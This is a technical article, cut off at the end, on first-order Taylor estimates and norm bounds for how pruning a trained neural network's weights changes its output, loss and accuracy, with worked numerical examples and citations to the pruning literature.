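# First-order Taylor bounds on how pruning changes a trained network's output, and where they break down

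## What pruning changes and how the damage is measured

Pruning a trained neural network means fixing some of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at zero. This saves memory and, on suitable hardware, time. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) lists over 23 million weights for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and 175 billion for the language model GPT-3. Researchers have pruned networks since the late 1980s.

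People often estimate the damage from pruning with a short calculus argument. According to this argument, the output can change by at most the size of the network's gradient times the size of the removed weights, so removing small weights does little damage. One version of the argument is a theorem, while another is only an approximation that holds close to the original weights, and the two are easy to confuse.

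### A network and its pruned copy

A network is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo, and a set of weights $W$, and returns an output $f(x; W)$, such as a score for each kind of object. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a non-linear function $\sigma$ to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A two-layer network computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$. Without $\sigma$, the two layers would be equivalent to a single layer with matrix $W_2 W_1$.

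Suppose the first matrix is the one on the left below, and pruning removes its two smallest entries:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2.0 & 0.3\\ -0.4 & 1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}2.0 & 0\\ 0 & 1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta = W_1'-W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0 & -0.3\\ 0.4 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The parameter change $\Delta$ is the pruned weights minus the original weights. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero, here 50%. For the input $(1, 1)$, the original matrix gives $(2.3, 1.1)$ and the pruned matrix gives $(2.0, 1.5)$.

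Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, write the general case as $f(x; M \odot W')$, where $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the weights entry by entry, and $W'$ may differ from the original weights. The weight change $\Delta$ is therefore minus the removed weights, plus any adjustments the method makes to the remaining ones.

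Some pruning methods remove individual weights anywhere in the network, while others remove whole units, such as filters in an image network. Cheng and colleagues point out that removing individual weights speeds up a network only with special software or hardware, whereas removing whole units leaves a smaller ordinary network.

Methods also differ in how many steps they take. One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights at once. To reach 80% sparsity gradually, a method could remove 20% of the original weights four times, or about a third of the remaining weights four times, usually with some further training after each step. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compared these schedules, mostly on image networks, and found one-shot pruning better at low sparsity and gradual pruning better at high sparsity. Each step of gradual pruning has a smaller $\Delta$ than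 one-shot pruning to the same sparsity, and the method can rescore the weights before the next step.

Further training, or fine-tuning, repairs some of the damage, which complicates any estimate made beforehand. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that choosing weights by the loss right after their removal assumes that accuracy before fine-tuning perfectly tracks accuracy after it. For the largest models the issue often does not arise, because retraining takes too much compute. Cheng and colleagues describe methods that prune such models without retraining them, some of which quickly adjust the surviving weights to compensate.

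### Three measures of damage

The first measure of damage is output distortion, the distance between the original and pruned networks' outputs on the same input, usually squared and averaged over many inputs. Unlike the other two, it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. The second measure is the rise in loss, the penalty that training reduces, which is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer. The third measure is the fall in accuracy, the share of inputs for which the top-scoring answer is right.

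These measures can disagree. Suppose a network outputs the probability that a photo shows a cat, and we test it on two photos of cats. The table compares the original network with three pruned copies. Distortion here is the average squared change in the probability, and the network's answer is "cat" when the probability is above 0.5.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Output distortion | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
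| Original | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.35 | 100% |
| Copy A | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.035 | 0.12 | 100% |
| Copy B | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.003 | 0.43 | 50% |
| Copy C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.55 | 100% |

Copy C has the highest distortion and loss but gets both photos right, while copy B's output has barely changed and it gets one wrong. Copy A has about ten times B's distortion, but its output changed in a way that reduced the loss to a third of the original's.

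Whether pruning can change a model's answer depends on the gap between its top two probabilities. Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the top answer can change only if the total variation between the original and pruned probabilities (half the sum of the absolute changes) is at least half the original gap. Photo 1's top two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, so the total variation must reach 0.40 before its answer can change. Photo 2's are 0.55 and 0.45, so 0.05 is enough. A bound on distortion therefore protects accuracy only where the gaps are wide enough.

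Real models show the same disagreements. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compressed language models can keep nearly the accuracy of the originals while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Felicio reports the opposite case. Two pruned copies of the language model Gemma-3-4B had the same average divergence from the original on school mathematics problems, and pruning had changed nearly the same share of their next-word choices. The copy made by deleting the smallest weights lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the copy made with Wanda, a method that also considers the size of each weight's input, gained 4.8 points. This is one model on one benchmark, but it is enough to show that the amount of distortion does not determine accuracy.

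Researchers also measure the damage in different ways. Cheng and colleagues define pruning as minimising the loss with at most a set number of non-zero weights. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) minimise the absolute change in loss, so a decrease counts against a candidate as much as an increase, and they report better accuracy with this approach. Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and found that nearly all reported changes in image-classification accuracy. The first-order Taylor argument usually concerns the change in the network's output, so applying it to loss or accuracy takes a further step.

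### Two sizes for a matrix

We also need to measure the size of $\Delta$, and two norms are common. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so for the $\Delta$ above it is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's length, where length is also the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This $\Delta$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 0.4)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(-0.3, 0)$. Every other input of length 1 gives an output with length between 0.3 and 0.4, so the spectral norm is 0.4.

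Before the non-linear function is applied, the layer's result changes by at most either norm times the length of the input. The input $(1, 1)$ has length 1.41, so the bound is 0.57 with the spectral norm and 0.71 with the Frobenius norm. The actual change, from $(2.3, 1.1)$ to $(2.0, 1.5)$, has length 0.5.

The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. The two are equal when, for example, all the removed weights are in one row. If the top row had contained 0.3 and 0.4, in that order, both norms would be 0.5, and the input $(0.6, 0.8)$ would produce a change of exactly that length. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the Frobenius norm can be as much as 64 times the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is still popular because it takes little compute and because deleting the smallest weights (magnitude pruning) minimizes it at a given sparsity.

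A larger $\Delta$ does not always mean more damage. If the two surviving weights in the earlier pruned matrix are changed from 2.0 to 2.3 and from 1.5 to 1.1, the output for the input $(1, 1)$ is $(2.3, 1.1)$, the same as before pruning, but the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$ grows from 0.5 to 0.71. The adjustment may increase the error on other inputs, so it helps only if real inputs tend to resemble the one it was fitted to.

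### Why anyone wants an estimate

The most direct way to prune a network would be to try every subset of its parts and keep the best. Molchanov and colleagues note that this takes $2^n$ evaluations for $n$ removable parts. VGG-16, the image network they worked with, has 4,224 feature maps (the channels that its filters produce), and $2^{4224}$ has 1,272 digits. Fixing in advance how many parts to keep reduces the count to a binomial coefficient, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) notes, but the count is still far too large to search, since there are about $10^{29}$ ways to keep 50 weights out of 100. Even removing parts one at a time and recording the loss takes a pass over the data for each remaining part, which Molchanov and colleagues judged to be too much computation for routine use.

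Searching over masks works on toy problems, where it gives an idea of what faster methods miss. Zhang and Papyan (2024), in *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning*, trained four-layer networks, 16 units wide, to separate two interlocking spirals. Their search first found the fewest units per layer that sufficed, then tried masks within that shape. A target of 95% accuracy left 25,992 masks to try. A target of 99.5% left 266,004,066, and they had enough compute to check only 63,208 of them. The search passed 95% with 30 non-zero parameters, while the best of nine pruning methods needed 44. The comparison slightly favors the search, which trained each candidate from scratch, but it suggests that the usual pruning methods keep more parameters than necessary.

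The shortcut is a saliency, a score that estimates how much damage the removal of one weight would do. Many saliencies come from derivatives. The derivative of the output with respect to a weight is a local slope: how fast the output changes per unit of change in that weight, at its present value. A first-order Taylor expansion extends the slope in a straight line,

$$f(w+\delta)\approx f(w)+f'(w)\,\delta,$$

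and removing the weight means setting $\delta=-w$. For several weights, the estimate adds up slope times change for each. It is cheap because one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives the slope of the loss for every weight at once.

The accuracy of the first-order estimate depends on the size of the weight being removed. Suppose a weight $w$ gives the output $1/(1+e^{-w})$, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. At $w=0.2$ the slope is 0.248, so the estimated drop in output from removing the weight is 0.0495, close to the true drop of 0.0498. At $w=3$ the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.045, so the estimated drop is only 0.14, while the true drop is 0.45. The actual change minus the estimate is called the remainder.

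The estimate can also fail when weights act together. If the output is $w_1 w_2$ and both weights equal 1, each slope is 1, so the estimated drop from removing both is 2, but the actual drop is 1. Molchanov and colleagues assume that parameters act independently, while acknowledging that they do not. They also write out the remainder, which involves the second derivative and the square of the removed quantity, but leave it out of the estimate, mainly because of the computation it requires. They add that ReLU tends to keep the second-order term small.

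### The transformer in outline

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most present-day language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of alternating attention and MLP blocks. Attention blocks move information between positions. They use weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each vector. The attention score of one position for another is the dot product of the first one's query with the second one's key, divided by the square root of their dimension. The softmax function turns a row of scores $s_i$ into positive shares $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ that add up to one, and the result at each position is the sum of the values weighted by those shares. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they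 suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its slopes almost vanish, as the curve above flattens at $w=3$. Each attention block runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side, and in a language model each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. MLP blocks treat each position separately. The original MLP is the two-layer network from before with constants added, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists newer variants, including the gated one in Llama 3. Each block adds its output to its input, and this residual addition carries an error in one block forward to all the later ones unless something cancels it. Normalisation keeps the vectors at a steady scale. In the Llama models, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), it rescales every vector to the same length before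 each block, so doubling a vector doesn't change what the block receives. After the last block, one more matrix and a softmax produce a probability for every possible next token, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually came next.

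## The first-order argument and the conditions it needs

For a fixed input, the network's output is a vector of scores $f(W)$ that depends only on $W$, the vector of all its weights. Pruning changes $W$ by a vector $\Delta$. If pruning changes one layer, the Euclidean norm of $\Delta$ is the Frobenius norm of that layer's change. If it changes several layers, the squared norm of $\Delta$ is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of their changes.

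### From the derivative to the estimate

The output Jacobian $J$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to weight $j$, following the general definition in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023). For a ResNet-50 that sorts images into 1,000 classes, $J$ has 1,000 rows and over 23 million columns. Multiplying $J$ by $\Delta$ gives the first-order estimate for every output at once.

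The argument starts from Taylor's theorem:

$$f(W+\Delta)-f(W)=J\Delta+R(\Delta)$$

This equation is exact for any $\Delta$ because the remainder $R(\Delta)$ is defined as whatever the first-order estimate misses. If $f$ is differentiable at $W$, the remainder shrinks faster than $\Delta$, meaning that $\|R(\Delta)\|/\|\Delta\|$ tends to zero as $\Delta$ does. The theorem in this form does not bound the remainder at any particular $\Delta$.

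The next line replaces $J\Delta$ with a product of two sizes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Each entry of $J\Delta$ is the dot product of one row $J_i$ with $\Delta$, so

$$\|J\Delta\|^2=\sum_i (J_i\cdot\Delta)^2\;\le\;\sum_i\|J_i\|^2\,\|\Delta\|^2=\|J\|_F^2\,\|\Delta\|_F^2 .$$

The spectral norm of $J$ also works here and is never larger. For a network with one output, $J$ has a single row, and both norms equal the length of that output's gradient.

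The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, which gives

$$\|f(W+\Delta)-f(W)\|\;\le\;\|J\|\,\|\Delta\|_F+\|R(\Delta)\| .$$

This bound is true, but using it requires knowing something about the remainder. Dropping the remainder leaves $\|J\|\,\|\Delta\|_F$, the local norm estimate. The $\le$ sign often remains, although it is no longer justified.

Papers that rely on the expansion treat the remainder in different ways. *Efficient Joint Optimization of Layer-Adaptive Weight Pruning in Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the expansion without its remainder as an assumption for small perturbations, and writes it as an equality. *Model-Dowser* (2026), which scores weights in models that handle both images and text, uses the first-order output shift only to rank the weights and says it does not aim to predict the exact shift. It also describes the formula as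 conservative, but this can fail where the slopes grow between the original weights and the changed ones.

### Two ways to get a valid bound

Both repairs come from following the output along the straight line from $W$ to $W+\Delta$. At a fraction $t$ of the way, the weights are $W+t\Delta$, and adding up the slopes along the line recovers the whole change exactly:

$$f(W+\Delta)-f(W)=\int_0^1 J(W+t\Delta)\,\Delta\,dt .$$

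Subtracting $J(W)\Delta$ from both sides gives a formula for the remainder,

$$R(\Delta)=\int_0^1 \big[J(W+t\Delta)-J(W)\big]\Delta\,dt ,$$

so the remainder measures how much the Jacobian changes along the way. Suppose it changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, meaning that moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes $J$ by at most $\beta d$ in norm. The bracket is then at most $\beta t\|\Delta\|$, and since the integral of $t$ from 0 to 1 is one half,

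$$\|f(W+\Delta)-f(W)\|\;\le\;\|J\|\,\|\Delta\|_F+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\Delta\|_F^2 .$$

Optimization theory uses the same condition for functions with a single output. *Convex Optimization* (2014) calls such a function $\beta$-smooth, and *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) states the inequality with the same $\beta/2$ term.

The other repair skips the expansion and bounds the integral directly. The Jacobian inside it is never larger than the largest one on the line, so

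$$\|f(W+\Delta)-f(W)\|\;\le\;\max_{0\le t\le 1}\|J(W+t\Delta)\|\cdot\|\Delta\|_F .$$

This is the path bound, which Garrigos and Gower cite as the mean-value inequality. It resembles the local norm estimate, but uses the largest Jacobian norm on the line instead of the norm at the start. With a single output, the slope at some point on the line gives the exact change. With several outputs, each may need a different point, so the general result is an inequality.

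The path bound also gives a lower bound on the size of any weight change that alters the network's answer. If the Jacobian norm never exceeds 10 and the answer changes only when the output moves by at least 0.5, then no $\Delta$ shorter than 0.05 can change the answer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives the smallest weight change that breaks a prediction from an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the weights.

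The path bound is hard to evaluate on a real network. Measuring the Jacobian norm at, say, ten points on the line from the original weights to the pruned weights may miss a peak between those points, so a sampled path bound is only an estimate. Layer-product bounds avoid sampling by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, but they are usually much looser.

### Two worked examples

Take a network that multiplies two weights, $f=w_1w_2$, with $w=(2, 0.5)$ and output 1. The slope for each weight is the value of the other weight, so $J=(0.5, 2)$, which has length 2.06. Expanding the product shows that the exact change is

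$$w_2\delta_1+w_1\delta_2+\delta_1\delta_2 ,$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes in the two weights. The first two terms are the first-order estimate and the last one is the remainder. Removing only one weight leaves the other $\delta$ at zero, so there is no remainder and the estimate is exact. Removing both makes the remainder $(-2)\times(-0.5)=1$. The Jacobian $(w_2,w_1)$ moves exactly as far as the weights do, so $\beta=1$.

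The second example is a function of one weight, $f=\tanh(w)$, at $w=3$. The curve rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at $w=3$, where its slope is 0.0099. The slope is largest at $w=0$, where it equals 1, and the slope never changes faster than 0.77 per unit of $w$.

| Removed | First-order estimate | Actual change | Local norm estimate | Bound with $\beta$ | Path bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
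| $w_2$ from $w_1w_2$ | −1 | −1 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| $w_1$ from $w_1w_2$ | −1 | −1 | 4.12 | 6.12 | 4.12 |
| both | −2 | −1 | 4.25 | 6.38 | 4.25 |
| $w$ from $\tanh(w)$ | −0.030 | −0.995 | 0.030 | 3.49 | 3 |

In the product, the local norm estimate is always too high. It happens to be a valid bound because the Jacobian only shrinks as the weights go to zero. When both weights are pruned, the first-order estimate is twice the true change, as it was when both weights equaled 1. Once the first weight is zero, removing the second changes nothing, but the first-order estimate uses both slopes at the starting point and so counts the loss of the output twice.

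For $\tanh$, the local norm estimate is too low by a factor of 34 because it uses only the slope at 3, and the weight crosses a much steeper part of the curve on its way to zero. The two valid bounds cover the change, but they are not very informative, since an output between −1 and 1 that starts at 0.995 cannot change by as much as 3.

Shorter steps make both the estimate and the bound more accurate. Recomputing the slope at 3, 2 and 1 and adding the three estimates gives 0.50 instead of 0.03, and applying the path bound to each of the three stretches lowers the total from 3 to 1.49. The true change lies between 0.50 and 1.49. Gradual pruning also works in stages, but it divides up the set of weights to remove and usually takes each weight from its full value to zero in one step, so it doesn't help with a single weight like this one.

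Zhang and Wang (2026) give a check for this kind of failure in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They study the same expansion, but for changes to a language model's activations (the values its layers compute) instead of its weights. They split the error into a quadratic term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and a remainder that grows with the cube of the change. Their reliability score is the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

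In the table's examples, the score is 0 when one weight of the product is pruned and 0.5 when both are, which matches the relative error exactly. For $\tanh$ it is about 3, a clear warning that the first-order estimate is unreliable. Adding the quadratic term raises the predicted drop for $\tanh$ only from 0.030 to 0.118, still far from the actual 0.995, because the second derivative at $w=3$, like the first, gives little information about the steep part of the curve.

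### Differentiability and kinks

Taylor's theorem needs a derivative at $W$, and the $\beta$ version needs the derivative to change gradually. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, proves that no finite $\beta$ exists for the squared loss of a single unit $\max(0, wx+b)$. None exists for the unit's output either. With $x=1$, the output's gradient jumps from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ across the kink, a change of length 1.41. So $\beta$ must be at least 1,400 for two weight settings 0.001 apart on opposite sides of the kink, and at least 1.4 million for two a millionth apart. Katende adds that the $\beta$ condition can still hold within a region where no unit crosses its kink.

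The local norm estimate can fail completely when pruning crosses a kink. Let $f=\max(0, w+1)$ with $w=-2$. The unit is off, so its slope is zero and the estimated damage from removing the weight is zero, but setting $w$ to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. The reliability score does not detect this error because both of its terms are zero.

The path bound still holds. The slope is 0 over the first half of the path from −2 to 0 and 1 over the second half, so the largest slope times the distance is 2, which is more than the actual change of 1. The general result is Clarke's mean value inequality, which Katende uses. At a kink, it replaces the single Jacobian with all the Jacobians found arbitrarily close by, together with their weighted averages, and takes the largest norm among them.

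Software computes slopes by automatic differentiation, which can give wrong values at isolated points. It applies the chain rule one operation at a time, and common practice sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. For example, $\max(0,t)-\max(0,-t)$ equals $t$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but with this convention the software returns 0 at $t=0$. Pruning can put a network at such a point, because removing every weight that feeds a ReLU unit with no bias makes the unit's input exactly zero.

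*Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) supplied the theory for these cases by defining a class of functions for which the chain rule still holds along curves. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) notes that this class includes virtually all functions used in machine learning. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) shows that, for functions made of smooth pieces, the gradient taken piece by piece also satisfies the chain rule. Wrong values at isolated points add nothing to an integral along the line, so the path bound also holds with the slopes that the software computes.

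### How small is a small change?

*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) proves a first-order formula for the change in loss when each weight $\theta_i$ becomes $\theta_i(1+\epsilon_i)$, for sufficiently small $\epsilon_i$. Deleting a weight, whatever its size, means $\epsilon_i=-1$, a 100% change. The theorem doesn't cover this unless the weight itself is small enough to keep the remainder small.

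Removing many small weights can also make $\Delta$ large. One million weights of size 0.01 have a Euclidean norm of 10, the same as a single weight of size 10. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) stress in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* that the linear model of the loss ignores terms of order $\|\Delta\|^2$ and the quadratic model ignores terms of order $\|\Delta\|^3$, so both are very likely to be wrong when $\|\Delta\|$ is large.

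How large a change can be before the first-order argument fails depends on $\beta$, a property of the whole network. Zhang and Wang found that the activation function's known second derivative was a poor guide to the network's curvature. The full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the activation function's at the changed unit, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. In their measurements, most of the error came from how the later layers responded to the change.

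Theory gives one case where $\beta$ is small. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) shows that in a fully connected network with random Gaussian starting weights and a linear last layer, the norm of the second derivatives falls roughly as one over the square root of the width, anywhere within a fixed distance of the start. A network 10,000 units wide would have about a tenth of the curvature of one 100 units wide. The result covers networks near their random start, whereas pruning happens after training, so it does not show that linear prediction works for today's very wide models. It also requires the distance to stay fixed as the network grows, but pruning moves the weights farther in wider networks. If the weights have a variance of 1, for instance, zeroing the smallest half of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix moves it by about 267, and doing the same to a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix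 moves it by about 2,670. *Fit without fear* (2021) adds that a non-linear function at the output destroys the effect at any width. Classifiers and language models usually end in a softmax, so their probabilities need not respond almost linearly to the weights even where their scores do.

### Which inputs the Jacobian covers

The argument so far holds for one input, because the Jacobian depends on the input. A bound that holds across inputs also needs a limit on their size, since pruning changes a layer's result by $\Delta x$, which doubles when $x$ doubles. For example, a bound in *Generalization Bounds for Magnitude-Based Pruning via Sparse Matrix Sketching* (2023) includes the size of the input as a factor and requires each layer's change to be a small fraction of the layer's norm.

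The inputs a network receives in use matter more than the largest possible input. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) writes the error in a pruned layer as $\Delta x$. The average squared error is then the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Delta\Sigma\Delta^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$. In the previous section's example, pruning removed weights of 0.3 and 0.4, whose squares differ by a factor of 1.8. Suppose their inputs are uncorrelated and have typical sizes of 0.1 and 1, respectively. Removing the 0.4 weight then adds 0.16 to the average squared error, while removing the 0.3 weight adds 0.0009, about 180 times less.

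Averages over calibration data can also miss rare cases. Suppose a weight multiplies a feature that is 0 for 99% of inputs and 10 for the rest. A random sample of 20 inputs has an 82% chance of containing none of the rare ones, and the measured slope for that weight is then exactly zero. The estimated effect of removing the weight would also be zero, but the output would change by ten times the weight for one input in a hundred.

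### What taking the norm leaves out

The product $J\Delta$ has a sign and depends on the direction of $\Delta$. The product $\|J\|\,\|\Delta\|_F$ has neither property. For $f=w_1w_2$ at $(2, 0.5)$, here are four changes of equal length, 0.206:

| $\Delta$ | First-order estimate | Actual change | Local norm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.2) | +0.425 | +0.435 | 0.425 |
| (−0.05, −0.2) | −0.425 | −0.415 | 0.425 |
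| (−0.2, 0.05) | 0 | −0.010 | 0.425 |
| (0.2, −0.05) | 0 | −0.010 | 0.425 |

Both weights increase in the first row, which pruning alone would not cause, though a method that adjusts the surviving weights might. The actual change in that row is larger than the local norm estimate, so the estimate is not a bound even for this simple function. In the last two rows, the effects of the two weight changes almost cancel, and the norm estimate is about forty times the actual change.

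The bound is tighter if it uses only the columns of $J$ that belong to removed weights. When pruning removes only $w_2$, the slope for $w_1$ does not affect the result, but the norm of the full $J$ includes it. Using only the removed weight's column gives $2\times0.5=1$ for $w_2$ and $0.5\times2=1$ for $w_1$, both exact, while the full norm gives 1.03 and 4.12. The full norm therefore favors removing $w_2$, as does magnitude pruning, although removing either weight changes the output by the same amount.

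The direction of $\Delta$ matters far more in a large network. If $\Delta$ pointed in a random direction among 23 million weights, the typical size of $J\Delta$ would be smaller than the local norm estimate $\|J\|_F\|\Delta\|_F$ by a factor of the square root of 23 million, about 4,800. Pruning does not choose random directions, so the real factor may be quite different, but the estimate could still be far too high. Leaving out the Taylor remainder can make the estimate too low, as it did for $\tanh$. These two errors can offset each other, so a measured change below the local norm estimate is not evidence that the network responded linearly.

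Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, give a picture of these directions. They measure how far a modified network has drifted from the original by half the output distortion. For small changes, the drift is

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top G\,\Delta,\qquad G=\text{the average of } J^\top J \text{ over inputs.}$$

The eigenvalues of $G$ measure how strongly the output responds to weight changes along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A norm bound on the drift uses only the largest eigenvalue, as if the output were that sensitive in every direction. In trained networks, a few eigenvalues are typically large and most are close to zero. For small recurrent networks with 4,611 parameters, trained to remember three binary values, Huang and colleagues report an effective number of sensitive directions of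 about 23. A large $\Delta$ that avoids those directions can still change the output very little.

The first-order argument holds only near the starting point, because the flat directions shift as the weights move. The paper's method takes a step along flat directions, trains briefly to pull the outputs back, and recomputes the directions when the drift passes a limit. In one test with large steps, the task loss rose to 6.6 times its original value without corrective training and to 3.6 times with twelve corrective updates per step. Smaller steps protected the network better than additional corrective training did.

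### Why the loss gradient vanishes and the output Jacobian doesn't

Training pushes the gradient of the loss towards zero, so at a trained minimum, a first-order estimate predicts that removing any weight will not increase the loss. The output Jacobian $J$ at the same weights can still be large, which predicts a large change in the output. Writing the loss gradient in terms of $J$ shows that these predictions are consistent.

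For the squared-error loss $L=\frac12\|f-y\|^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer, let $r=f-y$ be the network's error. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla L=J^\top r ,$$

and *Exact Gauss-Newton Optimization for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives the same formula for a batch of examples. If the network fits the data perfectly, $r$ is zero and so is the gradient, whatever $J$ may be. Differentiating once more gives the Hessian of the loss:

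$$\nabla^2L=J^\top J+\sum_k r_k\,\nabla^2 f_k .$$

The second part contains the errors $r_k$ as factors and disappears with them. The first part, $J^\top J$, is the Gauss–Newton matrix, and it remains. Putting both results into the second-order expansion of the loss gives

$$L(W+\Delta)-L(W)\approx\nabla L^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta=0+\tfrac12\,\|J\Delta\|^2 .$$

The loss rises by half the square of the first-order change in the output. Halving $\Delta$ halves this first-order change and quarters the rise in loss.

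In the product example, let the correct answer be 1, so that the original network has no error. Lowering $w_2$ from 0.5 to 0.45 changes the output by −0.1 and raises the loss from 0 to 0.005. Removing $w_2$ entirely changes the output ten times as much, by −1, and raises the loss a hundred times as much, to 0.5. The loss gradient at the original weights is zero, so the first-order loss estimate is zero in both cases. If pruning removes both weights, the first-order estimate of the output change is −2, while the actual change is −1. The Gauss–Newton form squares that estimate, so it predicts a loss of $\frac12(-2)^2=2$ when the actual loss is 0.5.

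For other losses, including the one that language models use, *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) gives the general split. The first part becomes $J^\top H_\ell J$, where $H_\ell$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the scores that go into the softmax. If there are only two possible answers and one has probability $p$, the curvature with respect to the difference between their scores is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, so the same small shift in the scores adds about 25 times less loss in the second case.

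Zero gradient does not imply zero error, but some descriptions treat them as the same condition. *Error whitening* (2026) describes the Gauss–Newton approximation as identical to the full Hessian at a minimum, which isn't always true. For example, if $f=w^2$, the correct answer is −1 and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(f+1)^2$, the minimum is at $w=0$. The Gauss–Newton value there is 0, but the true second derivative is 2 because the network still has an error of 1. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) states more precisely that the gap depends on the remaining error and the curvature of the network, and becomes negligible when the error is small. A language model's error never vanishes, since the same text can continue in several ways. The part of the Hessian that Gauss–Newton omits can still average out over the data, and it does so exactly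 if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies for every input.

Pruning methods often assume, without checking, that the gradient of the training loss is zero. Laurent and colleagues point out that training commonly stops early or uses other techniques against overfitting, so there is no reason to believe that it has converged, and the linear term should stay in the formula. The gradient of the output distortion is zero at the original weights however badly the network was trained, because the distortion is zero there and can't be negative. *D²Prune* (2026), a recent method for language models, sets the first-order weight term of a layer's output error to zero on the ground that the network has reached a local minimum. This is correct, but the term would be zero even without a local minimum, because that error is a distortion. Even if the gradient of the training loss is zero when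 gradual pruning starts, it is no longer zero after the first round of removals unless fine-tuning follows, because the network has moved away from the minimum.

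## Magnitude pruning and norm bounds that hold for changes of any size

The first-order argument needs a Taylor expansion because a network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights. But a single layer's output before the activation function is $Wx$, which is linear in $W$. Replacing $W$ with pruned weights $W'$ therefore changes that output by exactly $(W'-W)x$, with no remainder, even if pruning removes most of the layer.

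### One layer

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Lookahead*, write the earlier bound on this change as

$$\|Wx-W'x\|\;\le\;\|W-W'\|_2\,\|x\|\;\le\;\|W-W'\|_F\,\|x\| ,$$

where the subscript 2 marks the spectral norm. The squared Frobenius norm of the change is the sum of the squares of the removed weights. Exchanging a removed weight for a smaller one that survived always lowers this sum, which is why magnitude pruning gives the lowest Frobenius bound at a given sparsity.

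The spectral norm is the better target, since it gives the exact worst case. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-Adaptive Sparsity for the Magnitude-Based Pruning*, start from the spectral norm and then relax the problem to the Frobenius norm. The two norms can favor different weights. Suppose we must remove two weights from

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.30 & 0.31\\ 0.35 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Magnitude pruning removes the top row, and the Frobenius and spectral norms of the change are both 0.43. Removing the entries 0.31 and 0.35 instead raises the Frobenius norm to 0.47 but lowers the spectral norm to 0.35, so the worst-case change in the output is smaller.

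### The neighbouring layers

The one-layer bound does not account for how later layers change the error. Park and colleagues give the example of a linear network with one output, $u^\top Wx$. If $u_i$ is very large, removing even a small weight from row $i$ of $W$ can change the output greatly.

Their method, lookahead pruning, scores each weight by the damage to a block of three layers. Take a weight $w$ in layer $i$ that connects input unit $j$ to output unit $k$. In a linear network, removing it changes the product $W_{i+1}W_iW_{i-1}$ by $w$ times column $k$ of $W_{i+1}$ times row $j$ of $W_{i-1}$. The Frobenius norm of that matrix is

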